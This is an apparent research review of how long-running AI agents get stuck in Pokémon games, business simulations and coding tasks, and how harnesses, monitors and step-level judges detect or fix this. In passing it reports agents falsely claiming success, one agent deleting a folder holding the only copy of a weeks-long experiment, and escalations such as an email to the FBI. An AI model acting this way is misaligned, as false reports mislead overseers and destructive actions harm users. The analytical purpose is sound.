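The length threshold also requires a record of earlier successes. When Opus 4.5 was searching Silph Co., no Claude model had got out of the building, so there was no normal length to compare with. A limit of 40,000 steps would have seemed generous, but it would have ended the search, which succeeded after about 50,000.

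### Better harness or better model?

Corrections don't give an agent abilities it lacks, such as seeing a switch or remembering a route. The harness can supply some of these, and a newer model may have others. Most of the famous Pokémon runs changed the harness and the model at the same time.

In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They used the opening of Pokémon Emerald, in which the player passes 15 milestones, ending with a win over the first gym leader. Leading models given the game's images but no harness for memory and planning completed effectively 0% of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions and got stuck in conversations.

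The same models also struggled in the programming harnesses Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, where they often misjudged how far they had got in the game. They did much better in a harness that the organisers built for Pokémon. It could find routes and look up knowledge about the game, and it had separate helpers for battles, gym puzzles and checking whether the agent had completed an objective.

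This is strong evidence that the harness can determine whether an agent gets stuck, because the models and the game stayed the same. It doesn't show which part of the harness mattered, since the organisers' harness differed from the programming harnesses in many ways. Its designers also knew what kinds of obstacles the game contained.

Models differed widely even in the same harness. Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average to reach the first badge, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. Average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes.

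Sonnet's fastest and slowest runs differ by more than 14 hours, with the same model and harness. Most public comparisons have only one run of each model, so they could be very misleading. The times also depend on how quickly a model replies, since the game keeps running in the meantime. Gemini 3 Flash finished sooner than Gemini 3 Pro but took more actions.

Karten and colleagues also held a competition on this route, and 6 of the 22 teams with valid entries completed it. The winning team had a language model divide the route into smaller goals and write a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks through practice. Their agent finished in 40 minutes and 13 seconds, less than half the time of the best entry that relied on a language model throughout. This method is fast, but it requires practising the route beforehand, which an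 agent facing an unfamiliar obstacle can't do.

*SpeedrunBench* (2026) compares how many frames newer models take to play the opening of Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 won the first badge in 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol in 283,474 and Grok 4.6 in 477,140. At about 60 frames a second, those runs took from 45 minutes to more than two hours of game time. The human record is about 11 minutes. Kimi K3 got no further than receiving the Pokédex, an early item. A test that measured only whether the agent won the badge would have scored the first three models equally.

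Comparisons between the public runs are much weaker evidence. GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, far fewer than Opus 4.7 took, but their harnesses gave them different help and counted steps differently. GPT-5.1 later played Pokémon Crystal with a minimap, so comparing that run with one in which Claude had to keep its own maps would partly measure the value of the minimap.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's second run of Pokémon Blue, with the finished harness, took half as long as its first, but the model and its instructions had also changed, so the harness may not account for all of the improvement. Gemini 3 Pro easily beat 2.5 Pro in a race through Pokémon Crystal when both used the same harness. This is better evidence for the effect of the model, although it was only one race.

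The decision model Jev couldn't leave the first town in Pokémon Red without help, but it finished the game in September 2026 with a prepared guide, route-finding and coaching from Claude Opus 5. Because all three contributed to the win, it is hard to say which of them got Jev out of dead ends, or whether a different player would have done as well with the same help.

The best evidence that a better model makes a difference comes from runs in which the agent got further with less help, such as Opus 4.7's win in Pokémon Red and Claude Fable 5's in FireRed. The harness can't explain Fable 5's improvement, but the model's prior knowledge of the game might.

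Fable 5 had notes, so its win is consistent with the finding that models without a harness made no real progress in Emerald. But the win suggests that a stronger model can manage with a much simpler harness. An aid that gets one model unstuck may therefore be unnecessary for the next, and a developer who keeps it will have trouble telling whether it still helps.

### Agents that revise their own harness

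Building a good harness by hand takes a lot of work, and the designer has to anticipate where the agent will get stuck. Continual Harness, which Karten and colleagues introduced in May 2026, lets the agent change its own harness during a run. The agent can edit its instructions and memory, create helper agents and write short, reusable programs called skills. At regular intervals, a separate model call, the Refiner, rereads the raw record of the run and revises all of these without restarting the game.

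The Refiner rereads the raw record, whereas Gemini's harness in Pokémon Blue discarded the original messages after each summary. This difference matters because if a false claim enters the memory, the Refiner can at least look at the events behind it.

Continual Harness began Pokémon Red and Emerald with no memories or ready-made tools for the games. It reached early and middle milestones about as efficiently as a harness people had designed for Pokémon. These results don't cover the later parts of the games, where the Claude runs had many of their longest stuck periods.

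Karten and colleagues later tested Continual Harness on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games with hidden rules and scoring. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Continual Harness scored 20.54% and cost $774. The same model in another harness, Hermes, scored 8.25% and cost $5,674.

Continual Harness scored higher because it used far fewer actions, not because it got past more obstacles. It completed 64 levels and Hermes completed 70. On the levels each completed, Continual Harness averaged 1.48 times as many actions as the human baseline, compared with 15.30 times for Hermes.

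Different stopping rules exaggerate the difference in the number of actions. Continual Harness had to stop a game once it used more than five times the human baseline on a level, so its average could not have gone much above five times the baseline. Hermes had a limit of 10,000 actions, so it could finish levels very slowly. The stopping rules probably also account for some of the difference in cost. They are less likely to explain Continual Harness's higher score, since a looser limit would have given it more chances to complete levels.

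Karten and colleagues attribute the efficiency largely to skills. Saved skills produced 62% of Continual Harness's actions. Hermes often wrote similar programs, for example to find a route, but it seldom kept them. Only about 13 of its 18,717 tool calls (0.07%) saved a skill or a memory. An agent that has to rewrite its route-finder on each level risks making a new mistake each time.

Weaker models benefit less from being able to change their tools. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reviews several systems that allow this and notes that one of them, Continual Harness, stalled early with the small model Flash-Lite. Another, the coding agent Live-SWE-agent, writes its own tools as it works. It solved 77.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro. With the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, letting the agent revise its tools reduced the number of tasks it solved by 68.2%. The models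 most likely to get stuck may therefore be the least able to fix their own harness.

Repeated experience doesn't reliably help either. In Epoch AI's EBR-bench, published in July 2026, models did not improve over repeated games. In the *SWE-Trail* experiments on coding agents, a record of earlier failures made almost no difference to how many tasks the agent solved.

### Keeping false lessons out

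An agent that learns from its own history can also learn something false, and the harness then repeats the mistake. For ARC-AGI-3, Karten and colleagues had the agent rate each memory from 1, an untested guess, to 5, a repeatedly confirmed fact. Claude's notes in Pokémon often lacked this distinction, so Claude treated guesses about walls and exits as facts. But the model still assigns the ratings itself, and Karten and colleagues acknowledge that misleading evidence can still give the agent false beliefs about a game.

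In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model proposes limited changes to its harness based on records of its own runs, and the system keeps a change only if it passes tests on a set of tasks. In one example, the agent had been finishing without writing the required answer file. After a change to the harness, it wrote the file and checked it. The share of tasks completed rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, without any change to the models.

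This works because the system can rerun the benchmark tasks with and without the change. An agent in the middle of a long game or running a real shop usually can't do that, so it has to judge a new rule by what happens next, when many other things are changing too.

TokenEconomizer deals with this by checking its lessons against each new task. It collects short facts about a programming project, such as how to run the tests, and adds them to the agent's instructions. Used alone, these facts cut costs by 11.8% with Sonnet 5 and 14.3% with Opus 4.8, about two to three times as much as the loop guard did.

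The system got one of the facts wrong when it concluded that the agent should run tests on SymPy tasks with a program called pytest, which wasn't installed. The automatic check looked for the pytest command but didn't check whether it had worked, so it counted the agent's failed attempts on four tasks as confirmations. The next agent followed the advice and found that pytest was missing, and the system then dropped the advice permanently.

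It could change course so quickly because Li and colleagues had made contradictions count for much more than confirmations. A confirmation adds 1 to a fact's score, a contradiction subtracts 5, and a fact is dropped if its score falls below zero. Both lose a fifth of their weight with each task, so at the next task a new contradiction counts for 4, while even an endless series of earlier confirmations would add up to only 3.2.

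Claude's file on the blackout strategy had no such scoring rule. The rule would have helped only if something had recorded each blackout as a contradiction, but a check based on Claude's own account would have recorded it as a confirmation.

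## What ratings of single steps miss

Most of the stuck agents described so far acted on a false belief or a plan that couldn't work, and nearly all of them could have found evidence against it.

| Agent and place | False belief or bad plan | Evidence against it | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Cerulean City | The way on is through the southern wall | Failed searches of the wall | To the end of the attempt | Nothing |
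| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mt. Moon | Fainting leads to the far side of the cave | No road to Cerulean | At least eight blackouts | The critic's comments |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Erika's gym | An open path leads in | A tree on the screen | About 8,000 steps | Leaving and coming back |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Silph Co. | Items on the ground are worthless | Labelled items it never tried | Just over 50,000 steps | Picking up the key, apparently by chance |
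| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the thirsty guard | The guard wants Tea | No Tea anywhere it looked | Many hours | Not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, vending simulation | The goods have arrived, so the system has failed | The storage inventory | To the end of the run | Nothing |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, vending simulation | The business has failed | The date of a supplier's email | More than 800 messages | Noticing the date |
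| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, office shop | Give customers what they ask for | An employee's question about discounts | About a month | New tools, rules and models |
| GPT-5, building a website | The terminal is in the project's folder | The name of the current folder | 21 steps | An error when saving the work |

Only Gemini 2.0 Flash got unstuck by reinterpreting something it had already read. The other episodes ended through outside help, a detour, luck or an error message, or didn't end at all. Someone scoring every step might have flagged the problem sooner, but that depends on what the scorer rewards and can see.

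### A detour that scores worse than a wall

Suppose an agent in a game is two tiles from its goal, with a wall in between. The route around the wall takes 20 moves. If we count the distance in tiles, ignoring the wall, nine of those moves take the agent further from the goal and eleven bring it closer.

A judge who sees one move at a time gives 0.9 to a move towards the goal or an attempt to get through the wall, and 0.5 to a move away. These ratings are sensible if the judge doesn't know the route, because walking towards a visible goal is usually right, the wall might have a gap, and 0.5 allows for the chance that a move away begins a detour.

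An agent that takes the correct route gets an average rating of

(11 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.5) / 20 = 14.4 / 20 = 0.72.

Another agent never gets round the wall. In every ten moves, it pushes against the wall six times, walks two tiles away and walks the two tiles back. Its average is

(8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 8.2 / 10 = 0.82.

The stuck agent scores higher because the correct route contains more of the moves that the judge marks down. Adding up the ratings widens the gap, since the stuck agent's total grows for as long as it keeps moving. The successful agent finishes with 14.4, while the stuck agent has 16.4 after the same 20 moves. After 8,000 moves, about as many steps as Opus 4.5 spent at Erika's gym, the stuck agent would have 6,560.

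A better judge would score each move by how much it reduces the number of moves still needed to reach the goal. Each move on the correct route would then score 1, including the nine that lead away from the goal, so the whole route would score 20.

For a run that passes through tiles with remaining distances d₀, d₁, and so on up to dₙ, the total is

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (dₙ₋₁ − dₙ) = d₀ − dₙ.

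In this telescoping sum, every distance except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. An agent that walks in a loop finishes on the tile where it started, so d₀ equals dₙ and its total is zero, however long the loop is.

The stuck agent's pushes against the wall score 0 because the agent doesn't move. If its two steps away are the first two moves of the real route, they score 1 each, and the two steps back score −1 each. The original judge had wrongly rated the steps back above the steps away.

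But the better judge must already know the route. Anyone who knew d for every tile could tell the agent to step onto a neighbouring tile with a lower d, and the agent would never get stuck. In Silph Co., the judge would need to know that the Card Key mattered and where it was. For a shop, it isn't clear what the remaining distance would measure.

This way of scoring also gives no credit for learning. An agent that walks down a corridor, finds it blocked and walks back scores zero for the trip, even if it has learned to try elsewhere.

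### What the judge can see

Judges also differ in the information they have. A judge may share the agent's beliefs, know the facts, or see the history of the run, and each kind of judge would catch different mistakes.

A judge that assumes the agent's notes are true can still catch steps that don't follow from them. In the vending simulation, it should have flagged Claude 3.5 Haiku giving a supplier one second's notice of legal action, and o3-mini announcing a tool call but not making it. But it would have approved of the deliberate blackouts, much as Claude's critic at first supported the belief behind them.

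Real judges make this mistake too. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared language-model judges' verdicts with expert labels on 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents. In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product from the first row and said it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then said it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one called successful had failed.

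A judge would catch most of the errors in the opening table if it had the facts, such as which side of the cave the Pokémon Center is on, whether the goods are in storage and which folder the terminal is in.

Even partial information about a task helps a monitor catch failures. When Zhao and colleagues gave their monitor a coding task's requirements as well as its name, it caught 22% of the locked-in failures where the agent had ignored a requirement, up from 3%, and 32% of those where the agent had acted on a false assumption, up from 15%. For failures caused by the environment, the share rose only from 38% to 42%, since those tend to show in the agent's actions. The monitor still missed most failures of every kind, but a list of requirements is a small part of the information a fully informed judge would have.

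A judge that knows the facts can also misrate steps. If it knows that a wall is solid, it would rate the first search of that wall as low as the fortieth, although the first may have been a good idea. It would also give Opus 4.5 full marks for picking up the Card Key, which the model apparently did by accident. And it might let a small discount pass, because each one costs only a few cents.

A judge that sees the history could catch the discounts more easily, because Claudius had announced an end to them a few days earlier. It could also count the blackouts at Mt. Moon and the times the agent dug its way out of the cave. In the wall example, if the judge gives 0 for pushing against the wall after the first few attempts, the stuck agent's average falls from 0.82 to 0.28. That is below the 0.72 for the correct route, so the judge ranks the two agents correctly even without knowing the way round.

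The run's history helps a judge less when the agent keeps doing new things. Each page of GPT-5's website was new, and so was each building that Gemini searched for the Tea. A long run's history is also too large to read at once, so the judge would need a summary, which could leave out the same details that the agent had forgotten.

### Were the steps really competent?

A sceptic could object that many of these steps were never competent. They look reasonable only if the judge accepts the agent's description of the screen, and a judge who checked the screen would have rated them lower.

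The sceptic is right about the elevators that Opus 4.5 saw in the Rocket Hideout, because a judge with good eyesight would have seen that they were a pair of tables. At Erika's gym, such a judge would also have caught Claude walking past a visible tree, but would not have caught the many steps it took along bare wall.

The Card Key is a mixed case, because Claude both misperceived the key and ignored items in general. A judge who pointed out that the object was an item would also have had to say it was worth picking up.

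The Victory Road case is harder to settle because viewers disagree about whether Opus 4.6 could see the switches. Checking the screenshot would not have helped a judge who also didn't know what a switch looked like.

Poor vision explains little of the blackout strategy and none of the search for the Tea. The vending simulation contains no images, but the sceptic still has a point there, because almost any judge would have rated Sonnet's email to the FBI as a bad step from the email alone. Sonnet had earlier taken a restocking error to mean that the system had failed. That step mattered more, and a judge would have found it easier to excuse.

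In the office shop, quoting a price for tungsten cubes without looking up their cost was careless in itself. The agent didn't misread anything when it gave the individual discounts, and several had a plausible reason. GPT-5 made one unchecked assumption at the start of its run, then did a long stretch of ordinary work in the wrong folder.

So not every step in these runs was reasonable. Human labels from shorter tasks give a rough idea of how many steps are. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experts rated 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. In failed runs, they rated between 25.5% and 64.3% of the steps correct, depending on the type of task.

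These figures come from a strict rule. Once an agent made an error, every later step that depended on it counted as incorrect until the agent fixed the error or moved on to something unrelated. Repeating a failed action without really changing the approach also counted as incorrect. Under this rule, every page of GPT-5's website would count as incorrect, even if it looked sensible by itself.

### Can judges recognise loops and dead ends?

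No published study appears to have applied step ratings to the Pokémon or vending runs. The nearest evidence comes from agents that browse the web, operate a computer or write code, usually for tens of steps. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a test of judges on long computer tasks, uses pairs of runs to study near misses, but that analysis doesn't cover the most relevant failures, which are loops, stalls and gradual drift.

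In the study by Lù and colleagues, experts recorded whether an agent had gone through a cycle of actions without making progress. A GPT-4o judge, given the agent's actions and reasoning, detected 96.9% of the runs that contained such a cycle, and 80.4% of the runs it flagged did contain one. It was worse at recognising success. It detected 83.1% of the successful runs, and 69.8% of the runs it labelled successful were correctly labelled.

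Loops were more common than successes, which may be part of why they look easier to recognise. The published percentages imply that about half of the runs contained a loop and about a quarter succeeded, so a judge that always answered yes would have been right about half the time on loops but only about a quarter of the time on success.

Giving a judge more information can also make it miss more cycles. The smaller GPT-4o mini found 59.1% of the runs with a cycle when it had only the actions and reasoning, but 16.8% when it also had a screenshot and a text description of the final page. The final page reveals little about repetition, so it may have distracted the model from the list of actions.

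A fixed rule avoids that problem. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) built TraceProbe, a program that checks the records of coding agents for warning patterns. They applied it to 2,500 runs, in which five combinations of model and harness each attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One pattern, the search loop, is ten or more searches or file reads in a row with no edit or test in between.

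Search loops appeared in 56.1% of failed runs, but also in 41.1% of successful ones. They became more common as tasks got harder, rising from 34.2% of runs on easy tasks to 49.5% on medium and 67.6% on hard ones. Shu and colleagues therefore treat most of their patterns as clues that a task is difficult, rather than as explanations of why a particular run failed.

Their figures allow a rough check of how much task difficulty explains. If the chance of a search loop depended only on whether a task was easy, medium or hard, loops would have appeared in about 43% of successful runs and 50% of failed ones, a gap of about 6 percentage points. The actual gap was 15. Difficulty could explain more of it, since tasks within each group also vary in difficulty, but search loops may also be a sign of trouble in their own right.

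Other patterns were worse guides to a run's outcome. Successful runs lacked a recognised test near the end slightly more often than unsuccessful runs did (63.2% compared with 58.2%), so a judge who treated this as a fault would have penalised successful agents a little more often.

Shu and colleagues got more specific information by comparing a failed run with a successful run on the same task. When the two runs worked on different functions, they typically diverged about 20 steps before the failed run ended. That would leave time to intervene, but the comparison requires a run that has already solved the task.

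Dead ends seem harder for judges than loops. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 computer tasks into 2,814 smaller goals that an agent must complete in order. Some goals were impossible, for instance because they required a menu option that didn't exist. For each step, people recorded which goal the agent was working on, whether the goal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it.

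The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, read each run as a whole. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the labels, it scored 94.3 for recognising that a goal was complete, close to the human score of 97.6. It fell further below the human scores for recognising progress (74.7 against 94.1) and for feasibility (61.9 against 91.6).

The judge was too optimistic, marking goals as infeasible 5.1% of the time, compared with 15.3% for people. With reasoning switched off, the same model marked 9.7% as infeasible, and its feasibility ratings matched people's slightly more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that it can be hard to tell an impossible goal from one that nobody has yet found a way to reach. An option the agent can't find may not exist, or it may be in a submenu the agent hasn't opened.

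A judge that overestimates what is feasible will tend to encourage an agent to continue a dead-end strategy, such as the search for the Tea.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

If most steps in a failed run look acceptable, a judge might do better to look for the one that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines that step exactly. A mistaken action is a decisive error if the failed run would have succeeded with that action corrected and the later actions following correctly from it. When a run has several decisive errors, the paper chooses the earliest.

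Researchers collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours finding the decisive errors, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

Judges built on GPT-4o did poorly at finding the step where a mistake occurred. The best method showed the model one step at a time and asked after each whether there had been a mistake. It named the right step in 14.2% of cases on average, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. On the longest records, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy was close to zero.

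Reading the whole record at once was worse for finding the exact step but better for finding the right area. On the failures of one carefully designed system, this method found the exact step only 4.4% of the time but came within five steps 43.1% of the time. That could still save a person debugging a 100-step run a lot of reading.

Newer models do better, but not well enough to rely on. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six strong models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on runs of up to 200 steps. The best accuracy at finding the first mistake was 26.8% in software tasks and 32.3% in terminal tasks. Accuracy fell as the runs got longer.

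The annotators judged each step by what the agent knew at the time, which is fairer than judging with hindsight. They counted a step as an error only if it did more than observe the environment, was wrong given the available evidence, and led away from any path that could still solve the task.

The last condition fits badly with a game the player can't permanently lose. Walking past the Card Key doesn't close off any path, because the player can still come back for it. Under a strict reading of the definition, most of Opus 4.5's 50,000 steps in Silph Co. might not count as errors.

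The definition used by Zhang and colleagues has the opposite problem there. Claude would have got through the building if it had picked up the key on any visit and then played correctly, so each time it walked past the key counts as a decisive error. Choosing the earliest would single out the visit on which Claude had the least reason to think that walking past was a mistake.

In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. The losses from Claudius's discounts look similar, since cancelling any one discount would have made almost no difference.

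In 38.5% of the runs where a first mistake existed, the agent never noticed it. Of all failed software and terminal runs, 84.1% ended on a step that looked correct, so someone checking only the latest step would usually have had no warning.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) also finds that planning failures often arise early and can turn small, recoverable mistakes into the failure of a whole run. This is a reason to examine the plan most closely, but a rating of one click or edit may not cover it at all.

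### When checking each step helps

Step ratings work well when there is a written procedure to compare each step with. For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer support desk where the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and check eligibility before issuing a refund. A program inserted single faults into correct runs, such as a refund issued without the eligibility check. For four of the six types of fault, the final reply to the customer did not change.

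A small language model given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of those faults, depending on the type. It flagged the correct runs from which the program had made the faulty ones just as often, because the request and reply were identical in both.

When the same model checked each step, it caught all of those faults and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. It still caught only 18% of the promises that the fault program had added to the reply. The faults were artificial, and the runs had only about six steps.

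The result shows that an outcome judge can miss a serious fault that a step judge would find. But the support desk has a rule for what to do next, and most of the stuck agents had no such rule. Anthropic gave the office shop one by requiring Claudius to look up a price before quoting it, and a step judge could easily check whether Claudius had done so.

Step ratings can also help choose between finished runs. Fan and colleagues had agents attempt each research question eight times and used a judge to pick one attempt. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge, picking an attempt it considered successful gave the right answer 56.6% of the time, and picking by the share of correct steps gave 54.7%. Picking first by the judge's verdict on the outcome and then by its step ratings gave 64.2%.

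The improvement from 56.6% to 64.2% disappeared when the judge rated each step independently, without counting errors against the steps that depended on them, and the figure fell to 50.9%. A weaker judge did slightly better when it rated steps independently, perhaps because it couldn't trace errors reliably. The percentages fit a set of 53 questions, in which case the improvement would amount to only four questions.

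A specialised judge may be more reliable. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on steps that people had labelled, and it located first mistakes better than the much larger models did. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench. Choosing among attempts is practical for a task that takes an hour, but much less so for a game that takes months.

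Averaging step ratings can still mislead when agents stop at different points. In the runs that Fan and colleagues collected, Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to give up early on difficult tasks, before it could make more mistakes. The judges were also biased towards calling steps correct. They often gave that rating to neutral steps whose value would become clear only later, and a long, fruitless search consists largely of such steps.

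Length is also a problem when judging the whole run. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges comparing whole runs were fairly consistent below 4,000 tokens. Their accuracy dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several did worse than chance. They also tended to overlook a safety violation at the end of a run if the earlier steps had gone well.

### What outcome scores leave out

An outcome score would have ranked the two agents at the wall correctly, since only one reached the goal. Combining it with step ratings, as OpenClaw-RL does, also helps. If success adds 1 to every step's score and failure adds nothing, the correct route averages 1.72 and the stuck run stays at 0.82. But within the stuck run, pushing against the wall still scores higher than the two steps that began the correct route, so an agent that learned only from that run would learn to prefer pushing.

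The outcome also comes late. Opus 4.5's badge count stayed the same for tens of thousands of steps while it was in Silph Co. This showed that something was wrong, but it didn't show whether the agent hadn't seen the key or had seen it and walked on. When Opus 4.5 finally picked up the key, its score improved as much as if it had worked out the answer.

When a task is scored only on its final result, an agent that fails at the first of nine stages gets the same zero as one that fails at the last. The checks may also be too rigid. Lù and colleagues found that the automatic rules used by common web benchmarks passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. In one case, an agent correctly named the nearest national park in a full sentence but failed because the rule accepted only the park's name. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL ranked above GPT-4o under the rules but below it in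 the experts' ratings.

A good outcome can hide damage too. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The build succeeded, and the benchmark counted the task as solved. Rating the deletion would have been more useful than any score for the finished build, provided the judge knew what was in the folder.

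Checking milestones is a compromise between rating every step and waiting for the run to end. Judges are good at recognising when an agent has completed a smaller goal, and a long gap since the last one is a reason to look more closely. But an agent can pass most of its milestones and still fail. In the runs that Shu and colleagues examined, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode harness edited all the files that needed changing in 82.2% of tasks but solved only 64.2% of all tasks.

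Someone also has to choose the milestones in advance. This is easier for Pokémon, which has eight badges earned in a nearly fixed order, than for running a shop, which can go on for months without a comparable milestone.
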